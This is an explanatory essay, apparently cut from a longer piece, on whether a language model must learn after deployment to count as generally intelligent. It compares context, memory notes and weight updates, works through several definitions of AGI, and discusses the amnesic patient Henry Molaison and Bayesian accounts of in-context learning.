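# Must a language model learn after deployment to count as generally intelligent?

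## The question and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The companies that build these models do most of their work on them before release, and a model usually stays the same after that. Even so, a model often does better after a user corrects it. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as learning, and about whether a system that cannot learn after release could be generally intelligent, which roughly means able to handle the range of intellectual work that people can.

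Suppose an accounts clerk gives an AI assistant a stack of supplier invoices to sort into the firm's expense categories. The firm has its own habits, such as booking delivery charges with the goods they came with and splitting any software bill that runs past the end of the year. The clerk corrects the assistant ten times over a morning, and by the end it makes hardly any mistakes. The next day the clerk opens a new conversation, and the assistant makes the first of those mistakes again because it has kept none of the corrections.

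Whether this happens now depends partly on settings. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, turns memory on by default for individual accounts and off for company accounts, according to its *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. With memory off, the model works through the clerk's second morning without help from the day before.

### How a correction reaches a later answer

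A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes how they start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs become useful. Developers train the model first on an enormous body of text and then in further rounds that shape its behaviour. Praise or criticism during a chat does not change the weights. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called a fixed-weight model. Such models are still the norm. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, describes deployed models as largely static.

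The answer also depends on the context, which is the text the model can read when it produces its next output, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Developers measure context in tokens (words or fragments of words), and every model has a maximum, called the context window. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some windows now hold a million tokens or more. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. This is partly because every token can bear on every other, so the model has to keep track of n² pairs in a text of n tokens.

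Apart from chance in word selection, a language model's answer depends only on its weights and its context. A correction made yesterday can therefore change today's answer only if it changed the weights or the context.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and stores its notes. A tool is something the model can operate by writing a request, such as a search engine or a program that opens files. The harness carries out the request and puts the result into the context. When a model uses tools in a loop like this, developers call the model and harness together an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* offers the rule of thumb that whatever is not the model is the harness. External memory consists of files, notes or databases outside the model, which it can write to and later read back into context.

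With these parts in place, the clerk's correction can take three routes to a later answer.

The shortest route by which a model can learn from a correction is through its context. The correction stays in the conversation, so when the eleventh invoice arrives, the model's input includes the earlier exchanges as well as the new invoice, and its output changes as a result. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means a change in performance caused by examples or experience in the context, without any change to the weights. It lasts at most as long as the conversation. When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many harnesses replace it with a summary, which may leave out a detail that matters later.

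Saved notes last longer, but more steps can fail. Something has to pick out the correction as worth keeping, word it so that it makes sense outside its original setting, find it again at the right moment and put it into the context. Then the model has to apply it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that saves lessons after each task. It writes a rule of the form "when this situation arises, then do that" and files it under a question that a future agent might ask. The rule affects a later task only if the agent runs a search that finds it. Claude's chat memory is simpler, with short files sorted by topic that users can edit. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which a user can correct in one file so that every later conversation has the new one. For the clerk, the wording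 matters because a note such as "Invoice 4471 goes under stock" helps only with that invoice, whereas "Book delivery charges with the goods" will also help with next month's.

The remaining route is in-weight learning, a change in performance caused by updating the weights. The developer collects conversations, trains the model further on them and deploys the new weights. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has a much faster cycle, using people's interactions with the product to train a new version every five hours. In-weight learning takes up no room in the context, and what the model learns this way may carry over to cases that look rather different from the original, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

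The same survey notes that new training can damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Once a lesson has spread across the weights, it is also hard to tell how far its effects reach or to delete it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a tradeoff between weights and notes. Weights are quick to consult but fragile under editing and hard to audit, while notes take more computation each time the system uses them but can be inspected and, in principle, reversed. In the clerk's case, one firm's bookkeeping habits are wrong for most other firms, so a developer would not want them in weights that all its customers share. It could instead train a small set of extra weights for that firm and leave the main model alone. This is still a weight update, but it affects only that firm.

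*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional assignments, puts notes and weight updates into a single formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness has saved, and e for the experience available at step n. U is the procedure that turns that experience into changes in θ, s, or both. In a fixed-weight model, θ is constant and only s changes. The benchmark's definition of learning covers changes in either or both, provided the aim is to improve later work without losing useful earlier abilities. Accumulating saved notes does not by itself count as learning.

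Transformer uses "learning" more narrowly, to mean only the updating of weights. Under that definition, an assistant that consults a notebook is looking things up, not learning. This usage is reasonable, but it decides by definition a question one might prefer to investigate. The broader term, "learning in deployment", means improvement from experience gained while the system is in use, whether the system stores that experience in context, external memory or weights.

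### Three claims about what is necessary

Someone who holds that a language model must learn after release before it can count as generally intelligent could mean any of the following:

- learning in deployment is part of what "general intelligence" means;
- some kinds of work cannot go well without it;
- it has to take place in the weights.

These claims need different kinds of argument. The claim about meaning depends on how intelligence is defined. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the old idea of intelligence as the "ability to adapt to change", and on that view a system that never adapts falls short, however much it can already do. The claim about work is factual, and the answer could easily differ from job to job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of learning after deployment a huge problem for language models, while Anthropic's chief executive,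 Dario Amodei, has suggested that it may be easier to solve than it looks.

People disagree about whether a model must change its weights to learn after deployment, which is a question about mechanism. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a system that relies on context alone becomes inefficient as the context grows, and that a fixed model cannot keep up with fundamental shifts in its data or in what its users need. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* conjectures that in-context learning probably recombines the model's existing representations, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. It also gives the opposing case, with an analogy to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends that side outright, arguing that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The answer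 may depend on the kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes between a model meeting a new field and its existing knowledge going out of date, and asks whether the weights have to absorb each kind of change.

Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, suppose that general intelligence includes the ability to learn new things after deployment, and that a system can do this perfectly well through its context. Suppose also that for every actual job, someone can write the necessary knowledge into the instructions beforehand. Then the claim about meaning is true, but no job depends on learning after deployment and no weights need to change.

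Suppose general intelligence means only breadth, the capacity to do well across a wide range of tasks on the day of the test. A system could meet this definition without ever improving. A firm might still need an assistant that picks up its habits, because nobody there has ever written them down, and the assistant might need only a file of notes to do so. In that case, learning after deployment would be necessary for the job but not for general intelligence.

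The claim that a system's weights must change for it to learn anything new in use can also be true on its own. It would be true if examples and notes only ever called up abilities the model already had. But if breadth is enough for general intelligence, and developers train every skill that employers want into the model before release, the model could be both generally intelligent and useful to employers without learning anything new in use.

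A fixed-weight model could therefore meet both the definition's requirement and the job's. Adapting to change doesn't require storing the change in any particular place, and the clerk's employer cares whether the invoices end up in the right place. But this holds only if the credit goes to the whole system of model, harness and notes, since the model itself is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday. Tests of agents already work that way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent's score is a score for the harness and the model together. Anyone who objects that the model itself must improve is making the separate claim about weights, which needs its own argument. Whether notes are good enough for a particular job still has to be shown with evidence, and that evidence is easy to misread.

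### Other explanations of an improvement

The clerk's assistant did better at the end of the morning than at the start. It may have learned the firm's habits, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

The corrections may have cued a skill that the model already had. Accountants commonly count delivery as part of the cost of goods, and a model trained on a lot of accounting text may need only a hint that this firm does so too. This is prompt-driven behaviour: the prompt calls up an existing ability, and the model learns nothing new. The boundary is not sharp, because even a model that already knows the convention has to learn from the prompt that this firm follows it. If a single general instruction, such as "follow standard cost accounting", brought the same improvement as all ten corrections, that would favour this explanation. Test designers can also rule it out in advance.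 *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) builds its tasks around hidden regularities that a model could not have recovered from its original training.

The system may instead have looked up a stored answer. If the same supplier sends the same invoice every month, a record of last month's entry is enough to get this month's right, with no grasp of the rule behind it, and plenty of office work requires no more than that. Tablan and colleagues' experiment allows for this kind of lookup. The agent meets each task four times, and in one version it receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure and saves the decisive values word for word. Success on a later round could then come from learning the rule or from retrieving the saved values. Lookup is the likelier explanation if the improvement holds for exact repeats but disappears on new cases that fall under the same rule.

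Extra attempts and extra computation can also improve results without any learning. If a system succeeds on a fifth of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Longer reasoning before each answer can also help. In one setting of *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent that fails an assignment gets both diagnostic feedback and a second submission, so a higher score alone isn't enough to tell which one helped. An equal improvement in a system that gets the same number of tries and the same computing budget, but keeps nothing from one try to the next, would suggest that the attempts or computation were responsible. Benchmarks of learning make a similar comparison when they run the same system with and without its experience from earlier tasks, and define the gain as the difference in score. Because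 both runs face the same tasks, this also controls for the possibility that later tasks were easier.

Finally, people may have improved the harness. This matters more over months than over one morning. By the time a firm might report that its assistant has "learned the business", engineers may have rewritten the standing instructions, added a tool that reads scanned invoices or repaired the search. *How good is your harness?* criticizes agent benchmarks for combining the model and its harness in one score, and an office manager's impression also combines them. The sign of an improved harness is that a new copy of the assistant, with the current software and an empty set of notes, does just as well as the one that has been in the office since spring. The case is less clear when the agent has edited its own instructions in response to the clerk's corrections. Those instructions are part of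 the harness, but the edits came from experience in use, so an improvement that depends on them counts as learning in deployment, just as one that depends on saved notes does.

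## Definitions of general intelligence, and the patient who could not form new memories

Researchers have no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the definitions in use treat learning quite differently. With its memory switched off, the clerk's fixed-weight assistant improves over a morning but starts the next morning without that improvement. Whether this disqualifies it as an AGI depends on which of four well-known definitions one uses.

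We can also check the definitions against a human case. Henry Molaison lived for 55 years with a rather similar limitation, and psychologists measured his intelligence before and after it began.

### A score across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through a long list of psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

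Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes the whole history of the interaction so far (every observation, reward and action) and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which sends the agent observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that pays out no more than 1 in total reward.
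- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

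The formula has no separate term for learning, but it allows for learning through π, because the agent's next action can depend on everything that has happened to it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads then come up in 81 per cent of rounds and one head in only 18 per cent, so an agent that always guesses one does badly. An agent with the rule "guess whichever number has come up most often so far" will soon switch to two and win about four rounds in five. This agent has learned something about the coins without any change to its rule, because the rule uses a growing record of past rounds.

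The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construction called AIXI, also follows a fixed procedure. It begins with every environment in E as a candidate, weighted by simplicity. At each step, it works out how likely each candidate is given the history so far, considers every way the future could unfold, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, but its definition is complete and doesn't change as it learns.

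So fixed weights don't in themselves lower the score of the clerk's assistant, but its limited context does. Legg and Hutter compare a simple agent that uses only its latest observation with one that looks two steps back. In an environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, the simple agent can't find the pattern because it has no record of its last action. The assistant has the same problem in any environment where the best action depends on what happened the day before. A file of notes would recover some of the lost score if the file counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the model alone, the file belongs to the environment, and most environments in E have no such file.

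Some economists and statisticians would dispute Legg and Hutter's choice to give simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. A different weighting could change which agents rank highest, but the point about fixed programs would still hold because π would act on its history as before.

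### Efficiency at acquiring skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task, by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice. What matters to Chollet is how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skills. The definition takes three things into account:

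- priors, which are what the system already knows about a task before it starts;
- experience, which is the relevant information it receives while practising;
- generalization difficulty, which is how much of the solution the practice leaves the system to work out for itself.

In simplified form, each task contributes

skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks and over different courses of practice. Suppose that two assistants both end up filing nine invoices in ten correctly, one after ten corrections and the other after a thousand. If they began with the same knowledge, the assistant that needed ten scores higher. If it turns out that its developer had trained it on the firm's old ledgers, its priors were larger and its score comes down again.

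This is awkward to apply to a fixed-weight model because it isn't obvious what the learner is. Chollet distinguishes between an intelligent system and the "skill program" it produces, a frozen version of what the system can do at one task. For example, a neural network that has finished training on a game and now plays it with its weights unchanged is a skill program. On this reading, the intelligence lies in the training process, and the clerk's assistant is only its output. Training a language model takes far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so the process would rate as inefficient.

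One could instead treat the assistant as the learner, its context as its state and all its training as priors. In Chollet's formal set-up, an intelligent system has a state, which it updates after each piece of feedback and uses to produce behaviour for new tasks. The state can be any string of symbols, not just a set of weights, and the assistant's context is a string of symbols that grows with every correction. On this reading, the assistant would get credit for needing only ten corrections, with a large deduction for what it knew already, but it would lose that state overnight. The 2019 paper predates assistants of this kind and doesn't settle which reading is right, so anyone who applies the measure has to decide beforehand whether the learner is the assistant or the process that trained it.

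Large priors are also hard to measure, so Chollet proposes tests that rely only on knowledge people are born with or acquire very early, such as basic geometry, small numbers, and the facts that objects persist and that some things act on goals. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to work out for themselves, is based on this idea.

Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this covers everything people mean by the word. The doubt seems reasonable, since a retired judge who is slow to pick up new software may still reason very well about a hard case.

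### Ten abilities, with memory marked twice

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built up from about a century of test results. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

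| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Storage and retrieval test very different things. The retrieval points are for producing ideas and words fluently from stored knowledge (6 per cent) and for not making facts up (4 per cent). A model can earn them all with what it learned in training. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for accuracy.

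A system earns the storage marks by retaining new information. The tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools switched off, often after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. In one example, the tester teaches the system a procedure for cleaning up a certain type of dataset and asks it to clean one up a week later. In another, the system must keep using a writer's preferred punctuation without a reminder. The clerk's assistant, with its memory off, would get none of these marks.

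The system would also get little credit for what it learned during the morning. The closest item is "adaptation", which uses a card-sorting test. The person or system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", then work out a new one when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 scored zero on this item, which is worth 1 per cent of the total score. Remembering things later is worth up to 10 per cent.

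By this definition, learning in deployment is necessary for AGI. A system that stores nothing can reach 90 per cent at most, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits it. They don't insist that the storage be in the weights, but they suggest it might take the form of a small add-on module whose weights keep changing with experience. They regard very long contexts and database searches as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory.

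This definition leaves unclear whether an assistant's own file of notes counts as an external tool. Its example of a banned tool is internet search. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines rival definitions of AGI, finds that this one lets testers choose the conditions for memory tests and doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough. The same assistant could therefore get most of the marks for memory storage from a tester who allows the file and zero from one who bans it.

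It is also unclear how the models of 2026 would score. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better inside an agent's harness, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. Full marks for storage alone would have raised GPT-5's score from 57 to 67 per cent.

### Performance on a wide range of tasks

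A fourth approach is to look only at what a system can do and how well. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) divides performance into levels. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. The next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and systems at the top level outperform everyone. The comparison group is people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers.

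The first principle in "Levels of AGI" is to focus on capabilities, not the processes behind them, so fixed weights alone do not disqualify a model that can do the work. But the paper includes learning among the capabilities. It calls the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality" because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. This practical argument would no longer apply if developers could do so, which makes the requirement weaker than that of Chollet, for whom intelligence consists of learning.

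"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether a system must always pass certain tests, such as tests of learning, to count as general. The paper also places ChatGPT and other 2023 models at the "emerging" level of AGI, in a column whose description includes learning new skills. Those models had fixed weights, so that level can't have required a model's weights to change during use.

Several of the same researchers later took a clearer position in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists learning and memory as separate faculties among ten. Learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills, and memory means keeping them over time. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in new ones has a learning failure. The clerk's assistant has a memory failure by these definitions, because it takes in facts and later loses them. Burnell and colleagues note that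 many current systems learn only in training or in context, and say that robust, adaptive behaviour also calls for retaining what they learn. They accept any mechanism for doing this, and would test the whole system with its built-in tools instead of trying to isolate the model.

### Henry Molaison

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, had severe epilepsy. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, to try to stop the seizures. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison could form hardly any new declarative memories, which are memories of facts and events that a person can put into words.

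Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957, in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*. Molaison's IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 112 when Milner tested him in 1955. There was no sign of a decline, though the rise need not mean that the operation improved his reasoning, since fewer seizures or familiarity with that kind of test could each account for it. But in 1955 he also scored 67 on a standard memory scale, where 100 is about average, and gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27.

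He could still remember something for as long as he kept his mind on it. Milner once asked him to remember the number 584, and he did so for about a quarter of an hour by repeating it to himself constantly. A minute or so after he turned his attention to something else, he had forgotten both the number and that anyone had asked him to remember it.

Milner also had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Most people find this hard at first, because the hand seems to go the wrong way. Molaison made fewer and fewer errors over three days and kept the improvement from one day to the next, although each time he had no memory of having done the task before. Burnell and colleagues note that in humans the ability to learn skills can be separate from the ability to learn facts.

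Molaison's above-average IQ of 112 and his ability to hold a conversation and solve crosswords suggest that he was generally intelligent, but IQ tests are poorly suited to detecting an inability to form new memories. Writing about intelligence tests in general, Legg and Hutter call them "static" because they measure what a person knows and can work out now, without directly measuring how the person learns and adapts over time. They would prefer "dynamic" tests, in which the tester gives feedback after each problem and observes how the person uses it. Molaison might have done well on a short dynamic test and failed one that ran over several days.

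The definitions give different results for him, much as they do for the assistant. He couldn't have reached 100 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because he would have lost most of the marks for storage. On Chollet's measure he would have been nearly normal at learning to trace a star and very poor at learning the way to a new office. He would score lower on universal intelligence wherever success depends on facts from more than a few minutes ago, but that measure sets no minimum score for being intelligent.

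It seems wrong to say that Molaison lost his general intelligence in the surgery. If so, a definition that strictly requires lasting storage describes something narrower than what people ordinarily mean by the term, perhaps the full set of abilities that a healthy adult has. A defender of the requirement can reply that people call Molaison intelligent partly because he learned normally for 27 years, and that someone who had never retained anything would never have become intelligent. That is true, but a language model also went through a long period of learning, in its training. The case suggests that a mind can remain intelligent after it stops storing new facts, but it doesn't show whether a mind can become intelligent without ever having stored any.

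Forming new memories may still matter a great deal to what jobs an intelligent person can hold, even if it isn't part of being intelligent. In a 1968 follow-up, Milner, Suzanne Corkin and Hans-Lukas Teuber reported that the patient had a job at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. After six months of going there every weekday, he couldn't describe the place, the work or the route. Few jobs that call for his IQ of 112 would have been open to him.

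Molaison differed from a language model in several ways. Most importantly, his brain still changed with practice, which is how he got better at mirror drawing, whereas a fixed-weight model without saved notes retains no facts or skills between conversations. He also kept some ability to form declarative memories, and eventually learned the layout of a house he moved into after the operation. But the assistant can keep a whole morning's corrections and several long manuals in its context, while he could keep a three-digit number in mind only by repeating it. His difficulties at work therefore don't show that the assistant would have the same ones, since a day's work that was impossible for him may be easy for it.

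### Whether a notebook can be a memory

People with memory loss often carry a notebook, and philosophers have long asked whether its contents count as their memories. Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss the question in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too.

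Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she brought it to mind, because the information was already in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, and that we would explain his trip in the same way, by what he wanted and what he believed. The only difference is that his information is outside his body, and they see no reason why that should matter. So Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They limit this to cases where the notebook is there whenever Otto needs it, he can easily get the information from it, and he trusts it automatically. They add, more tentatively, that he should have consciously accepted the information at some time in the past.

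An assistant meets these conditions fairly well if its harness puts its notes into the context at the start of every conversation. One that has to decide to search its notes is less like Otto, since it may have no cue that a relevant note exists. An assistant that trusts its notes without checking them can also carry a mistake from them into its next answer.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the best-known objection to Clark and Chalmers's view in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001). They argue that something can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. On their view, Otto reads his notebook much as he would read a street sign, and all the thinking goes on in his head. Human memory also has characteristics that a notebook lacks, such as the tendency to recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. A defender of Clark and Chalmers can answer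 that these are quirks of human memory, and that a creature without them could still remember things.

Applied to a language model, the objection excludes more than its supporters might want. Otto has some of his knowledge in his brain and has to read the rest. A fixed-weight model takes in everything it learns after release by reading. Yesterday's notes and the correction from two minutes ago both reach it as text in its context. If the notes aren't memory because the model has to read them, then the earlier part of the same conversation isn't memory either. One could accept this and say that such a model remembers only what is in its weights, but most people wouldn't say that about an assistant that has just used the clerk's last correction.

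A practical worry remains about giving a model credit for its equipment. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, but they admit that this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also point out that a system with internet access can pass a test of historical knowledge just by searching for the answers. This worry has less force for notes that a system has written from its own experience. The assistant can't use a search engine to find out what the clerk said yesterday. If it gets this right today, it must have picked out what mattered, recorded it and found it again, as people expect a memory to do.

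### Frozen skills and fast learning

The most direct argument that a fixed set of skills can't amount to general intelligence starts from Chollet's point that developers can give a system almost any particular ability with enough training data, so having that ability is weak evidence of general intelligence. Skills also go out of date. Suppose a program beats a professional at a strategy game in a five-game match. Over a hundred games, the professional studies the program's habits and finds ways to exploit them, while the program, if it can't learn, keeps falling for the same tricks. When we say that a person has a skill, we normally assume that the person can adjust in this way. A skill that can't adjust is less useful, even though the two may look identical in a short test. Most jobs are more like the hundred games than the five. Since no one can train a system beforehand for every change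 it will meet, the argument concludes that general intelligence must be the ability to learn quickly from a little new information.

Legg and Hutter provide some support for this. They say that solving a difficult problem at once is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. Their example is Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat him in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in machines, also considers learning from experience central to intelligence.

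But "frozen" can refer to the program or to its behaviour, and the argument is only valid if it refers to behaviour. Deep Blue was frozen in both senses. AIXI is frozen only as a program, so it would adapt to the new rules of chess, and faster than Kasparov. A language model lies somewhere between the two. People who make this argument often add that AI systems need vastly more practice than humans to reach the same standard. That is true of training, but a trained model can get a new task right after seeing as little as the clerk's ten corrections in its context.

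The main reply to the argument is that breadth can take the place of fast learning. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGIs, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, do many kinds of task, work in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth must come with reliable performance, and that a model that writes code or does mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't general enough. Their objection is to the quality of the models of that time, so better training could meet it without any learning after release.

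The reply from breadth has some merit, because how new a task is depends on how much it differs from what a person already knows. An accountant who has worked for twenty firms has much less to learn at the next one than a school-leaver would. An accountant who had worked for ten thousand firms would have even less to learn, and might seem to learn remarkably fast while doing little more than recognising which earlier firm the new one resembled. The result would be the same for the employer. Molaison's case also shows how much a person can do in conversation and on tests with existing knowledge, long after they have stopped retaining new facts.

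Breadth can't eliminate the need to learn. The accountant still has to find out which kind of firm this is, and a firm can adopt a rule next month that no other firm has used. An opponent who studies the system's habits will look for situations that its training didn't cover. In the easier cases somebody can write the missing information into the instructions, but in the harder ones nobody knows the answer beforehand, and the system has to learn it from its own successes and mistakes. The harder cases are more common in some jobs than in others, so the argument from breadth can be convincing for one kind of work and fail for another.

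## Examples in a prompt: a new skill or a cue to an old one

A fixed-weight model can learn from its successes and mistakes only through text that reaches its context. The simplest case to study is a prompt with several solved examples followed by an unsolved one. For the clerk's assistant, the corrected invoices are the solved examples and the eleventh invoice is the unsolved one. Models often do much better with such examples, and researchers have disagreed for years about why. The examples might teach the model something, or they might only indicate which of its existing skills to use.

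Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a long list of temporary numbers, called activations, and recalculate these lists layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, taking more from the tokens that match it best. When the model fills in the category of the eleventh invoice, its calculation includes information from the ten before it. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes in-context learning as a process in which the examples change the activations while the weights stay the same.

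Language models develop this ability during training on ordinary text, without developers programming it directly. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) traced much of it to pairs of nearby phrases that follow a similar template, as the entries in a list do. When they removed these pairs from the training text, the accuracy of in-context learning fell by 51 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when they removed text at random.

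### Choosing among rules

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model acquires many "concepts" in training and works out from the prompt which of them applies. Bayesian inference is the standard way to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. One starts with a weight for each possible rule (the prior), multiplies it by how well that rule predicts the examples, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (the posterior). *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the resulting prediction as a weighted average, which in simpler notation is

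P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | rule, examples) × P(rule | examples), where the sum runs over all the rules

Suppose the assistant considers only two rules the firm might follow for delivery charges, booking them with the goods or booking them under transport. From its training, it gives the first rule a probability of 20 per cent and the second 80 per cent. Clerks make mistakes, so they follow the firm's rule only nine times in ten. A charge booked with the goods is therefore nine times as likely under the first rule as under the second. The odds on the first rule start at 1 to 4, and each such example multiplies them by nine.

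| Examples booked with the goods | Weight on the first rule | Predicted chance that the next one goes with the goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% |

Three examples have reversed the assistant's expectation, although both rules were there from the start.

Now suppose that the firm follows a third rule: delivery goes with the goods on invoices from the first half of the month and under transport on the rest. If this rule starts with a weight of zero, it stays at zero however many invoices fit it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Each early invoice multiplies the odds between the other two rules by nine and each late one divides them by nine, so after equal numbers of both the assistant is back at 20 and 80 per cent.

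The result is very different if the third rule starts with a small prior, say one in a million. Each pair of invoices, one early and one late, fits this rule nine times as well as it fits either of the others (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.9 × 0.1). After seven pairs, the third rule has about 83 per cent of the weight.

So the Bayesian account is compatible with examples teaching a model new skills. The theoretical agent AIXI is also Bayesian, and it can adapt to any environment in its set because it gives each one a prior probability above zero. Whether examples can teach a language model a new skill depends on how wide a range of rules the model can consider. It might give the half-month rule some probability even if that rule never appeared in its training data, because dates, halves of months and exceptions appeared there separately.

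Nobody can list the rules inside a large language model or determine their priors, so it is hard to use the account to predict what a model can't learn. Xie and colleagues' proof applies to artificial text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes. "In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences" suggests that a real model may also depart from the formula by settling on the single most likely rule instead of averaging over the rules, in which case its performance could improve in sudden jumps.

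### Fitting a rule while reading

Other researchers have asked whether a transformer can work out a rule from scratch during its forward pass, the single run of calculation from input to output. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers only on number puzzles. Each puzzle had a hidden list of 20 numbers, w. The model received several inputs, each also a list of 20 numbers, x, along with its output w·x, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It then had to predict the output for a new input.

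Each prompt had a new w, drawn at random from a continuous range, so that w had almost certainly not appeared in training. The trained models were still nearly as accurate as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a linear rule and the best possible one for this problem. In these puzzles, 20 examples are normally enough to determine w exactly.

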